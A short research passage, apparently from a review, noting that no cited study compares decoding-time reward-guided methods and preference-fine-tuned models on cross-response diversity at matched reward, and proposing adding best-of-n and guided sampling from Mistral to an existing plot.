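None of the experiments described here compares decoding-time and fine-tuned models on variety across responses at the same reward. ARGS, PPO and DPO had fairly similar rewards in Khanov and colleagues' test, but the diversity score measured variety only within each response. Karouzos and colleagues compared many responses to each prompt but included no method that uses a reward during decoding. Slocum and colleagues came closest. They plotted diversity against the average reward from a separately trained reward model, but all their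 models had been through preference training. Adding best-of-n and guided sampling from the original Mistral model to that plot would provide the missing comparison.
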